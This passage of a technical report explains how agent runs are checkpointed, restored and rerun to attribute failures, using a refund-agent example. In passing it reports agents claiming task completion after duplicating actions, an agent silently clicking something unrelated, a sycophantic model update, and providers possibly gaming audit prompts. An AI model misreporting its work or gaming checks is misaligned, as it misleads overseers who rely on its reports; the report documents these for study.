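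These rates show that changing the order only replaces one error with the other, as expected from the output commit problem. They don't measure how often agents fail in practice, because the researchers placed every failure at the worst possible point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which compares the new recovery systems, finds that all of them still require reconciling the agent's records with what outside services have already done.

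The service can help prevent duplicate actions by accepting idempotency keys. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on tasks in which a request timed out or otherwise failed. When the service had carried out the request and only the reply was lost, the stronger models checked before trying again and repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they repeated the action in 56% of cases. Allowing a key on every such request reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall, and no retry that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

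Li's agents had not been restored, so they still had a record of sending a request. A restored agent is probably worse off, because it has no record of the first request and no reason to check for it. It also can't reuse a key that the rollback erased. The harness would have to store the key outside the state being rolled back, or derive it from something fixed, such as the order number.

### Failures that spoil an experiment

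Missing internal state, inconsistent internal state and changed external state are all serious problems when restoring copies to find out why an agent acted, even if the copies never touch anything real. Comparing changed copies with unchanged ones doesn't remove the problem, because both start from the same faulty state. The comparison is fair, but it concerns an agent that never existed. In the refund case, a copy that looks up the kettle order today finds that the original has already refunded it. All 20 unchanged copies might then refuse the refund, and removing the note would appear to make no difference.

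Getting different outcomes from a rerun is a danger in a release procedure, because repeating the tests until they pass defeats their purpose, but in an experiment those differences are part of what the investigator wants to measure.

The effects a restored agent has forgotten matter only when it can act on the real world. In an experiment, the copy must not remember the payment, and any simulated services must also start from the state before it. ACRFence's log could provide part of this simulation by returning the original receipt to any copy that requests the same refund. A copy that requests a different amount would need a simulated payment provider, because declaring a fork doesn't stop the new payment from being real.

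Khan found another fault that can silently ruin an experiment. LangGraph can pause an agent until a person approves or rejects its next step. An investigator might fork the run at that pause and answer yes in one copy, then no in the other, to see what the approval changed. LangGraph stores the second answer but continues with the first, so both copies would act on the yes and the investigator would conclude that the approval had made no difference. LangGraph reused the first answer in all 80 of Khan's runs with two Claude models. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the same test, and Khan fixed the fault in LangGraph by changing how it reads the stored answers.

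## Capturing databases, memory services and models run by others, 2025 to September 2026

A snapshot of a whole sandbox doesn't capture the services the sandbox reaches over the network. Even if the refund agent's harness ran inside the sandbox, a copy started from the snapshot would reconnect to the order database, the memory service, the payment provider and the model as they are when the copy runs.

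How much of a service's earlier state an investigator can recover depends on what the service offers. Some databases can create a separate, writable copy of an earlier state. Most other services offer only their ordinary operations, so someone has to work out how to undo each operation. Customers of a hosted model often can't tell whether anything has changed.

### Branching a database

A database that keeps old versions lets a copy of the refund agent read the orders as of 14:02, but the copy also needs somewhere to write. Restoring a full backup for each copy would be slow and use a lot of storage. Several newer databases offer branches instead. A branch is a separate database that starts from a chosen state and accepts its own changes. It shares unchanged data with the original through copy-on-write.

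*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of these databases work. Neon, a cloud version of the widely used database PostgreSQL, keeps a log of every change. To create a branch, Neon marks a position in that log. The branch shares everything before the mark, then keeps its own log. Neon rebuilds old data from the log when a program asks for it. Dolt stores each table as a tree of small blocks and identifies each block by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing a row creates new blocks only along the path from that row to the root of the tree. A branch is a pointer to one root, so Dolt can create it almost instantly.

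*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than people and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper doesn't say how many agents and people were counted or over what period, so we can conclude little more than that agents did both more than people.

Ang and colleagues tested the databases' speed with a program that repeatedly creates a branch, changes some of its data, runs queries to judge the result and sometimes deletes the branch. The program does this for five kinds of work, including tree search, in which an agent tries many sequences of actions and extends the promising ones. None of the six systems finished all five within two hours. The table shows how many steps the two most capable systems completed.

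| Work | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | 25 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cleaning data | 26 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Tree search | 33 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Simulation | 348 of 1,000 | unfinished, number unknown |

Neon starts a separate server for each live branch, and its cloud service allowed only 20 at a time. Dolt ran all its branches on one server, and its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated. On smaller versions of the same work, Neon took up to 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and up to 1,500 times as long to switch to one, but some of Dolt's reads took about 4,000 times as long as Neon's.

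With a limit of 20 branches, the shop would have to run its 60 copies in three batches. Each batch should include some copies of every kind. If all the copies without the note ran in the last batch, anything else that changed in the meantime could look like an effect of the note.

Reproducing a failure is the closest of the five to an investigation. Suppose one of 1,000 recorded transactions made the data break a rule. The program branches from a state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and checks the rule. If the rule is already broken, the program starts again with the first 250, and so on. It needs about ten branches to find the transaction. Five of the six systems finished this work, and the sixth failed because the company behind it blocked the researchers' access. The method can't explain why an agent made the transaction, because it replays the transactions without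 running the agent.

The speed limits may not last. In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added branches to MatrixOne, a database that adds new files but never changes stored ones, so a new branch needs only a copy of the list of files. Cloning a 100-gigabyte table took 0.2 seconds and 314 kilobytes, compared with 115 seconds and 34 gigabytes for a full copy. MatrixOne finished the software-development work in 139 seconds, while Dolt took 1,939. Most of the researchers work for the company that develops MatrixOne, and they didn't compare it with Neon.

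MatrixOne can also list the rows that differ between two branches, which would show the shop what each copy of its agent had changed. But it keeps unnamed past states for only about a day. Unless somebody names a snapshot in that time, the state from just before the refund may be gone before the owner investigates.

If a running program has already read from a database, a correct branch has to include everything the live session depends on, such as open files, cached data, changed tables and variables stored in the terminal. In an example from *Agentic Data Environments*, an agent loads data into a Python program, inspects the database's schema (its tables and columns) and then tries out other schemas. If someone returns only the database to an earlier branch, the Python program still has in memory columns that the branch doesn't have. Copying only the program also fails, because the copies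 would share the tables.

The refund agent would have this problem if its harness kept the order in memory to avoid looking it up twice. Someone also has to redirect the copy to the branch, because its memory still contains the live database's address.

DAPLab, which also wrote this paper, has a tool meant for such combinations, called Checkpoint-lite. It uses a component's own branches where they exist and saves everything else through the operating system. In an early test, it saved a gigabyte of memory and files in 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for Podman with CRIU.

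### How Planarian undoes remote calls

Guo and colleagues built their system, Planarian, for services that have no branches. It records how to undo whatever the agent does to them. The agent's calls go through a proxy, a program that receives each request and passes it on to the service. The calls follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that servers use to offer tools to agents.

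Planarian takes a snapshot between tool calls, usually while the model is working on its reply:

1. It waits for all running commands and remote calls to finish, and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes the processes in the sandbox.
3. It saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS. After the first snapshot, it normally saves only the memory that has changed.
4. It notes the current position in the proxy's log of remote calls.
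5. If every part has succeeded, it marks the snapshot as complete. It then unfreezes the processes and lets new calls through.

Planarian's approach resembles older coordinated checkpoints, in which all processes stop and clear their channels before saving. Planarian waits for every call to finish, so there are no messages in transit to record. Unlike the processes in those checkpoints, however, the remote service saves nothing, and a position in the log, such as after call 41, stands in for its state.

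To return to the snapshot, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes any later calls in reverse order, and restores the files and finally the processes.

To be able to undo a change, the proxy must save the old data first. Suppose the agent sends the order database a command that marks the kettle order as refunded. The proxy turns this into three commands, which the database runs as one transaction. The first copies the rows about to change, in which the order is still "delivered". The second is the agent's own command. The third records the keys that identify the affected rows. To undo the change, the proxy restores the old values and deletes any rows that the agent's command added.

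The proxy refuses any request it can't make reversible, so the service never receives it. The prototype can reverse only database commands, so the shop would have to write its own compensating action for payments. Otherwise, the refund agent couldn't pay refunds. Planarian also can't undo changes made before the shop installed it, because nobody saved the old rows.

Guo and colleagues measured how much Planarian slows an agent down, using 50 tasks in which an agent changes a PostgreSQL database. They recorded the requests of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna and replayed them with and without Planarian, which took a snapshot after every request and also rolled back the sandbox and the database. Requests to the database took 1.3 times as long with Planarian, but the total time rose only 3% because the model's replies took up much more of it than the database requests did. They did not measure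 how exactly Planarian restored the database.

Another of their tests suggests that taking snapshots can affect an agent's results. An agent played video games while Planarian saved the game after each step. The researchers suspected that the pauses might change the game's timing, so they added a version that took snapshots but never returned to them. This version scored higher than an agent without snapshots, but lower than one that could go back. Comparing restored copies with an original that ran without snapshots could therefore mislead an investigator.

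### When other people use the same service

Planarian guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent reads or writes. This assumption is reasonable for a private test database but not for a shop's orders. If an employee has changed the kettle order since the agent did, restoring the old row also erases the employee's change.

Undoing the agent's calls doesn't restore the database to its earlier state, even if nobody else touches the kettle order. If the shop rolls back the agent's changes at 15:00 to where they stood at 14:02, it gets the 15:00 database without those changes. This suits a repair, because the shop keeps other customers' orders from the past hour. But an experiment needs the database as it was at 14:02, including stock levels and other orders.

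Guo and colleagues also expect each tool call to change only one service, which they say is typical. The shop's refund tool changes the payment provider's ledger and the order database, so the proxy would need to know how to undo both changes.

Planarian restricts forks even more. It cuts a forked sandbox off from any service that can undo changes but can't create branches, because copies that write to the same table would interfere with one another. If the order database ran on Neon or Dolt, each copy could have its own branch. Otherwise the shop would have to run its copies one after another and roll back after each, while new orders kept arriving.

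A payment provider may offer neither branches nor a reliable way to undo a payment. *Agentic Data Environments* suggests that outside services should give access to earlier versions of their state. If a service doesn't, the paper suggests approximating it with recorded responses or a simulation.

### Memory stores that disagree with themselves

A memory service often stores the same note in several forms. Besides the text, it may keep an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning and helps the service find notes relevant to a request. It may also store summaries of many notes and links between notes. These forms can change at different times.

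Suppose an employee corrects the note about small refunds at noon, but the service updates its search index only at night and its summaries only on Sundays. At 14:03 the refund agent may still read a summary that recommends small refunds, or its search for refund advice may miss the corrected note because the index still describes the old one. *MRMS* (2026), a design for long-term agent memory, describes a related fault as common, in which an outdated embedding can still bring up a claim after someone has corrected it. MRMS treats the text record as authoritative and checks search results against it before they can influence the agent.

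An investigator's snapshot has to preserve such disagreements. The corrected note and the old summary both existed at 14:03, so a snapshot that contains both is accurate, and the agent may have acted on that combination. The snapshot should also include the index, because an agent restored with an index rebuilt from the saved text might find different notes than the original agent did. MRMS allows such rebuilding when its developers replace the software that produces the embeddings.

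Saving the notes and the index at different times creates the opposite error, in which the snapshot shows a disagreement between them that never existed. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a mechanism in Manu, a database for embeddings, that could help. Manu logs each change with a timestamp and keeps markers that show how much of the log each part of the database has processed. A search can wait until the index is recent enough. An investigator could save the markers with the snapshot to work out which changes the index included when the agent searched it.

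*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that stored memories drift from the original record when an agent repeatedly summarises them. "One customer gave us a good rating after a small refund" might become "customers appreciate small refunds" and eventually "refunds improve ratings". If the service overwrites each summary with the next, an investigator can't recover the wording that the agent read last week.

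Few researchers have worked on returning such stores to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 66 with forgetting it, while only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include three different abilities: returning a stored fact to its earlier value, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the count is probably too high for the last of these. The survey counted publications, so it doesn't show how many commercial memory services can restore an earlier state.

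Ding and colleagues also found that deleting a note usually removes it from one place but leaves the summaries made from it. If the shop deletes the refund note from some copies of its agent and those copies pay refunds as often as before, the note may not have mattered, or the copies may have read the same advice in a summary.

Developers may not know which notes an agent used. In the research for *MemoSync* (2026), a tool for managing a coding agent's memory, nine participants could see the memory store but not which items their agent had selected for a particular turn. The exact context for that turn would show those items, if the harness recorded it.

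Putting every form of a note in one branchable database would avoid some of these problems. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small database for agent memory that runs inside a web browser and handles both ordinary tables and searches by embedding. A branch is just a timestamp in a shared log, so an investigator could make 20 versions of an agent's notes with little overhead. In the preview version, though, exported snapshots don't include branches, so the investigator would have to merge or discard the 20 versions before saving the database.

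### Tools that change behind a fixed name

The harness receives tool definitions as text and can easily save them, but a saved definition doesn't determine what the tool does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in the MCP server for GitHub, a service where programmers store code. If an agent creates a repository, the storage space for a project, by sending only a name, version 1.4 of the server makes it private, while version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the 1.4 definition may leave out the privacy setting because it expects a private repository. If a server still running version 1.3 handles the request, the repository will be public.

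They also tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and a made-up tool. The model requested an action, and the researchers changed the tool's default setting while the request was waiting for permission. All 12 requests then had the new effect, although the model had chosen them under the old definition.

A tool can change while its definition stays the same. DBHub, a server that gives agents access to databases, has a read-only mode. Version 0.22.2 carried out a request that changed the data despite this mode, but version 0.22.6 refused the same request. A snapshot therefore needs to include the server's version as well as the tool's definition.

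Recording a server's version isn't always enough to capture its behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same requests to 16 MCP servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to give different responses although every recorded version number stayed the same. A version number identifies a server's code, but the response can also depend on data and services that the code uses.

An investigator may be unable to look up an old tool definition. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, notes that their registry keeps versions of server descriptions and addresses but not of tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists 18 patterns of change in these definitions, from reworded descriptions to tools that developers have added, replaced or removed.

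Saved permissions have a similar weakness. According to *SchemaCaps* (2026), the code editor VS Code ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies if the tool's definition changes. If a developer has extended a tool since the user approved it, a restored agent may have permission to do more with it than the user agreed to.

The shop can reduce these risks by saving every definition and tool result as it arrives. It can also keep the old program for any tool server it runs itself, but has only the saved definitions and results for servers that others run.

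### Models behind a fixed name

The shop also knows its model only by name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a model's name refers to a whole system of weights, hidden instructions, safety filters, software and hardware, and that providers can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model was called GPT-4o throughout. A refund agent running on that version might well have been more likely to accept a customer's claim about a promise.

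Providers also offer dated model versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which should stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis checked this with the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI sent with each reply to identify the setup that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, with the temperature at zero and all other settings fixed. Each of the four dated versions returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no single fingerprint accounted for as much as a fifth of a version's replies.

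This doesn't show that the weights changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and two groups of servers could run the same weights with different hardware or software. But a customer can't use the fingerprint to confirm that two copies of an agent ran on the same setup. OpenAI now lists the fingerprint as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface leaves it out.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives better evidence of silent changes. The researchers asked each model for a single token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. They repeated this every hour for more than four months on 189 model services and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius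 AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Companies also retire dated versions of their models. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On February 19, 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Haiku 3 on April 20. It has deprecated most of its models about a year after their release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are studying. It has committed to keeping the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, the shop couldn't rerun the refund if the model had been retired, even with a perfect copy of everything else.

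A provider may hold part of the context too. OpenAI's Responses interface can store a conversation on OpenAI's servers, so the harness needs to send only the newest message and a reference to the earlier ones. A snapshot of the harness might then contain the reference but not the text. If OpenAI later deletes the conversation, the reference is useless. The shop can avoid this by saving the full text itself, but it may never receive the model's hidden reasoning in readable form.

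### What an outside auditor could capture

Suppose a consumer group hires an auditor to find out why the shop's agent pays unjustified refunds, and neither the shop nor its suppliers will help. The table compares how much of the agent's state the shop, its suppliers and the auditor could each save.

| Part of the agent | The shop | The supplier | The auditor without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and tool results | Everything the harness sends and receives | Whatever passes through its service | The auditor's own conversations |
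| Sandbox | Files and programs | Same, if it hosts the sandbox | Nothing |
| Order database | A branch or backup | Same, if it hosts the database | Nothing |
| Memory service | Notes it can export or has retrieved | Notes, indexes and summaries | Nothing |
| Outside tool servers | Definitions and results it received | The program and its data | Current definitions, if public |
| Payment provider | The shop's own transactions | The full ledger | Nothing |
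| Hosted model | Name, settings and replies | Weights and configuration | Current behaviour, if public |

The auditor could still pose as a customer and ask for refunds, sometimes mentioning a promise and sometimes not. With enough attempts, this would show whether mentioning a promise affects the agent's decisions today. It couldn't isolate the effect of the note, which the auditor can't see or remove. The attempts may also influence one another, because the agent can write a new note after each conversation and read it in the next. If all the requests that mention a promise came first, the auditor might mistake the effect of these notes for an effect of the promise, so the two kinds of request should be in random order.

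An auditor who knows which model the shop uses and can buy access to it can at least watch that model for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary replies. The auditor finds prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because a tiny change to the model can alter how often it gives each one. The auditor then sends these prompts regularly and compares the answers. The researchers tried this on 131 model services from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of its kind.

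Such monitoring has to begin before the incident so that there are earlier answers to compare with. It can show that the model has changed since the refund, but it can't restore the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who recognises the test prompts could adjust a new version to give the old answers.

Ristea and Mavroudis also discuss a stronger check that needs the provider's cooperation. The provider would run the model in protected hardware, which would sign each reply together with a record of the exact weights and software. An auditor could then verify that two replies came from the same setup without seeing the weights. This would require special hardware and a system for managing the signing keys, which they say doesn't yet exist for commercial AI services.

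The shop could make the model easier to audit by choosing an open-weight one, running it on its own computers, and saving the weights and software. The auditor could later use the same files if the shop agreed to hand them over. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company wouldn't give the same assurance, since almost all the suspected silent changes in the four-month test affected rented open-weight models.

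## Rerunning copies to find the step that caused a failure, 2025 to October 2026

When an agent fails after 40 steps, its developer usually wants to know which step to fix. Much of the early research on this question used Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of agents. People read the record of each run and marked the agent and the step responsible. Researchers then tested whether a language model could find the same step from the same record. The 14% accuracy that Shah cites comes from this test. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the original results as 25.5% on one part of the collection and 8.8% on the other.

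Some of the mistakes had little to do with understanding the failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the record and reminded the model of the instructions the annotators had followed, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the collection from 6% to 24%.

### Labels made by reading

The labels were also uncertain. The decisive step is supposed to be the earliest one at which a correct action would have led the run to succeed, but the annotators chose it without rerunning the agent to check.

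Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the runs and thought the label was uncertain in 14. In seven, they found no clear error at the marked step. In nine, the agents had tried several approaches in turn and made different mistakes in each. One team of agents looked for a web page by scrolling and later through a calendar. During the calendar attempt, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click on something that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. It isn't obvious which agent to blame. GPT-5 found the marked step in 53% of the runs with clear labels and 7% of the others. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some of the models' low scores came from bad labels.

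High scores can mislead too. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs of customer-service agents that dealt with simulated airline and retail customers. In three of their sets of runs, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. On Who&When, the same rule is right for only 12% of one part, and always picking the first step is right for 16% of the other. The last-step rule did well on the customer-service runs because those agents mostly failed by giving up and handing the customer to a human. Nothing they had done before that made the task impossible, so there was no decisive step to find, and by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up.

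Naagarajan and Streif also used execution to look for decisive steps. After each change an agent had made to the database, they tested whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. A change had made this impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In those failures, always picking the last step as the decisive one did little better than guessing.

### Correcting steps and planting errors

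The obvious way to test whether changing a step would have prevented a failure is to change it and rerun the task. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to label failed runs automatically. A language model that has seen the correct answer goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes a small correction at each step. The system reruns the rest of the task after each correction, and labels the earliest step whose correction leads to success as the cause of the failure.

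The system reruns the task only once per correction, so a lucky success can produce a wrong label. Suppose a copy with a useless correction still has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the first 20 corrections are all useless, the chance that at least one of the 20 copies succeeds anyway is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The system would then stop and label a harmless step as the cause of the failure, so it probably tends to pick steps that are too early. The correcting model also has access to the answer. Its instructions tell it not to reveal the whole solution, but a correction could still include a hint that the original agent had no way of knowing at that point.

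Zhang and colleagues also took successful runs, spoiled one step in each and kept the runs that then failed. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a much larger scale in *Who&When Pro*. They replayed a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserted one error and let the agents carry on. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, each labelled with the agent, the step and the kind of error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the collection to train a model for finding errors, the collection includes only errors that turned a success into a failure.

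By October 2026, models found planted errors in single-agent runs so reliably that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left those runs out of its tests as nearly saturated. That is a big change from the earlier 14%, though the tests differ. A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one because it interrupts a run that was otherwise going well. Planting errors also can't explain a failure that has already happened, such as the shop's refund, because it creates new failures whose cause researchers already know.

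### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, from June 2026, starts from a failure that has already happened. It treats the run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with a rule for how each one depends on earlier ones. At step *k*, the variables are:

- *sₖ*, the state the agent decides from, meaning its instructions, tool definitions and all messages so far;
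- *aₖ*, the action the model draws, partly at random, given *sₖ*;
- *oₖ*, the result the tool returns.

When the run ends, a user-supplied function gives it a score *y* between 0 and 1. In the kettle example, *y* could be 1 if the agent paid and 0 if it refused.

An intervention sets one variable by hand and leaves the rules for the others alone. The agent then makes all its later decisions again. Shah defines five interventions:

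| Intervention | What changes at step *k* | Example from the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model decides again from the same state | Ask the agent again whether to pay |
| Action | The system forces a chosen action | Make the agent refuse |
| Observation | The system replaces a tool result | Have the memory search return nothing |
| Context | The system edits the earlier messages | Delete the sentence about the promise |
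| Policy | Another model takes over from here | Let a newer model finish the case |

Each intervention needs many copies, and Shah measures the share that end badly, with a confidence interval. If 5 of 20 copies pay the refund, for instance, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 11% to 47%.

Shah's method looks for the step that caused a failure by resampling each step in turn. It keeps the recorded actions before step *k*, asks the model to decide again at step *k*, and lets the copy run to the end. Resampling gives the agent no new information or corrections, so any change in the outcome comes from the agent choosing differently.

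There is a complication, which is that redrawing an early decision also redraws every later one. Suppose the refund agent always looks up the order and always fetches the same note, but having read both, it pays only 60% of the time. The original agent happened to pay. Resampling each step would give these results:

| Step resampled | Copies that pay |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% |
| Fetching the note | 60% |
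| Deciding on the refund | 60% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Redrawing either the lookup or the decision lowers the share of payments by 40 points. The lookup comes out the same every time, so redrawing it has an effect only because the copy later gets another chance at the decision. This makes the lookup appear to matter as much as the decision.

Shah picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that is the decision on the refund, the last point at which trying again could have saved the $30.

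The rule is sensible, but its result depends on how many copies are run. If redrawing some late step rescues 2% of the runs, the effect probably won't show up in 20 copies, but it would in several thousand, and the rule would then identify that step as the cause. Resampling also finds only causes that lie in the agent's own chance decisions. If the note made the model pay every time, all the copies in the table would pay, and redrawing any step would have no effect. The owner would then have to use a different intervention, such as replacing the result of the memory search.

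Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, avoid the complication by not running the copies forward. To test whether an agent failed because of how its harness managed the context, they keep everything before a decision fixed, edit the context, and compare only the model's next action with and without the edit. They argue that full reruns can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Their method would work well for the kettle, because the next action is the payment itself. It works less well when a decision causes harm 20 steps later, since a different next action may not change the outcome.

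### Failures that need two mistakes

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose the refund agent pays only if it fails to check the staff's messages for the promise and then also overlooks the 30-day limit. If it gets either right, it refuses. Suppose also that each mistake has a 30% chance of happening again when the model redraws that step. The original agent made both. The chance that a copy pays depends on which of the original mistakes the system keeps:

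| Original mistakes kept | Chance that the copy pays |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| Only one of them | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

The chance of payment in the bottom row is 100%. Redrawing either mistake lowers it to 30%, so each mistake seems responsible for 70 percentage points. Together that makes 140 points, but redrawing both mistakes lowers the chance by only 91. The chance in the top row is 9%. Adding either mistake raises it to 30%, so each seems responsible for 21 points, and the total of 42 is well short of 91.

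Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. This means adding the mistakes back in every possible order and averaging how much each one raises the chance of payment when it is added. The failure to check adds 21 points if it is added before the other mistake and 70 if it is added after, so its share is (21 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45.5 points. The overlooked limit gets the same share, and the two add up to 91.

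In one of Shah's own tests, the method used simulated reruns to estimate shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about zero for a third that didn't. The estimates added up to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91.

The latest-step rule would have identified only the overlooked limit as the cause, because it came second. If either mistake alone had been enough to cause the refund, the rule would have identified only the failure to check, because redrawing the later mistake would change nothing while the earlier one still stood. Shapley values divide the blame equally in both cases.

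However, they need a lot of copies. A run with ten steps has 1,024 possible combinations of kept and redrawn steps, and 20 copies of each would make 20,480. Shah therefore samples orders at random within a fixed budget. Keeping a later action after redrawing an earlier one can also be odd. A copy that has just searched the staff's messages and found no promise might still have to behave as if it had never looked.

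Both of Shah's validation tests used small synthetic models with a planted cause instead of real agents. The calculations found the planted step, but the tests don't show how well the method works on a real agent's failure. The demonstrations with a support agent used imitation tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that the paper gives no figure for how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions.

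### Copies that succeed by luck

Resampling measures how much an agent's results vary by chance. The same variation makes it hard for an investigator who corrects a step to tell whether the correction worked. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using 536 failed runs on web tasks from three agent frameworks. Restarting each task from the beginning, up to three times and with no hints, rescued 6.9% of the runs. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer rescued only 4.3%, and having another model criticise the answer rescued 3.7%.

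Successful runs also sometimes failed by chance when repeated. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, with the same settings and the temperature at zero, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A run that fails after a planted error might therefore have failed without it. This risk is probably smaller when most of the run is an exact replay, as in *Who&When Pro*, but a single failure still doesn't prove that the planted error caused it.

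One of the successes was dubious. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and the pages the agents opened did not contain the data. In one rerun, the agent answered 30% and admitted it was relying on general historical patterns. The answer was correct, so the run counted as repaired, although the agent still hadn't found the data.

Luan and colleagues then tried changing one step. Their tool rebuilds a run from its log up to a chosen point and lets the agents continue live from there. When a detector chose a suspicious step and the tool added an instruction about what seemed to be wrong, 20.2% of the failures became successes on a single try. Intervening at a random step without such evidence rescued 3.7%, and intervening at the last step rescued 1.3%. The detector-guided intervention clearly helped, but the test doesn't separate the effect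 of choosing the right step from the effect of good advice. Ruling out luck would also require rerunning unchanged copies from the same step.

### ReplayRCA

In October 2026, Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis made those unchanged copies part of the score in *ReplayRCA*, a test of how well models diagnose other agents' failures. The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and so on. Each diagnosis goes through four steps:

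1. The diagnosing model reads the whole failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It chooses one step, *t*, and one action, *a′*, to replace the agent's original action, *aₜ*.
2. The system resets the simulation and repeats all the recorded actions before step *t*. It checks that every tool result matches the original byte for byte.
3. The system carries out *a′*, shows the agent the result and lets the same agent finish the task alone. It does this five times.
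4. The system does the same five times with the original action *aₜ*. These are the placebo continuations.

If *S* is the number of successes out of five, the score is

*ρ*(*t*, *a′*) = *S*(*t*, *a′*)/5 − *S*(*t*, *aₜ*)/5

Canale and Soulis call this "causal repair" and express it in percentage points. In one run, the agent failed because its e-mail to a customer about late-delivery compensation was missing or incomplete. Two of the diagnosing models replaced the e-mail, and the agent then succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 for the placebo, a score of 60 points (80% − 20%). Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. It scored −60 because none of its 5 continuations succeeded, compared with 3 of 5 for the placebo.

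Five continuations are few for a single failure. If replacing the e-mail had made no difference and five of the ten copies had succeeded anyway, at least four of those successes would be among the copies with the replaced e-mail about one time in ten, by chance. The average over many failures is much more reliable, but the shop has only one refund to explain, so it would need more than five copies of each kind.

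The system discards or shortens any free text in the replacement action, so the diagnosing model can't use it to pass advice to the agent. This improves on methods that correct a step and add an explanation, because a good explanation might help the agent at any step, even one that didn't cause the failure.

Canale and Soulis also screened the failures. An agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task. They then restarted the failed run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and kept it only if at most one of five unchanged continuations succeeded. Of 78 candidates, 62 passed, and their unchanged continuations succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. The test therefore covers mistakes that agents make reliably, and would have excluded the kettle refund if it was a one-in-ten accident.

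Even with these stubborn failures, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing. Without subtracting this placebo rate, a diagnosis that did nothing would have scored 27.7 points instead of roughly zero. The gap between 27.7% and 3.5% also suggests that an agent's chance of recovering depends on where it restarts, so a placebo rate measured at one step can't be used for another.

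Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models tested, with 51.3 points and a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so the scores don't establish a ranking. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to 47.4 points when it had room to reason for longer, which would have moved it from last place to fourth. The results do show that models could repair about half of these failures with a single action, though no model succeeded on five of the 62.

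The researchers also tested whether the last step is a good place to intervene. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change, but 28.1 when it had to change the last one. Always choosing the last step had matched up to 96% of the labels in the customer-service runs, but here it lowered the score. The score was still well above zero, as some of these agents had failed only at the end, for instance by leaving out one final action.

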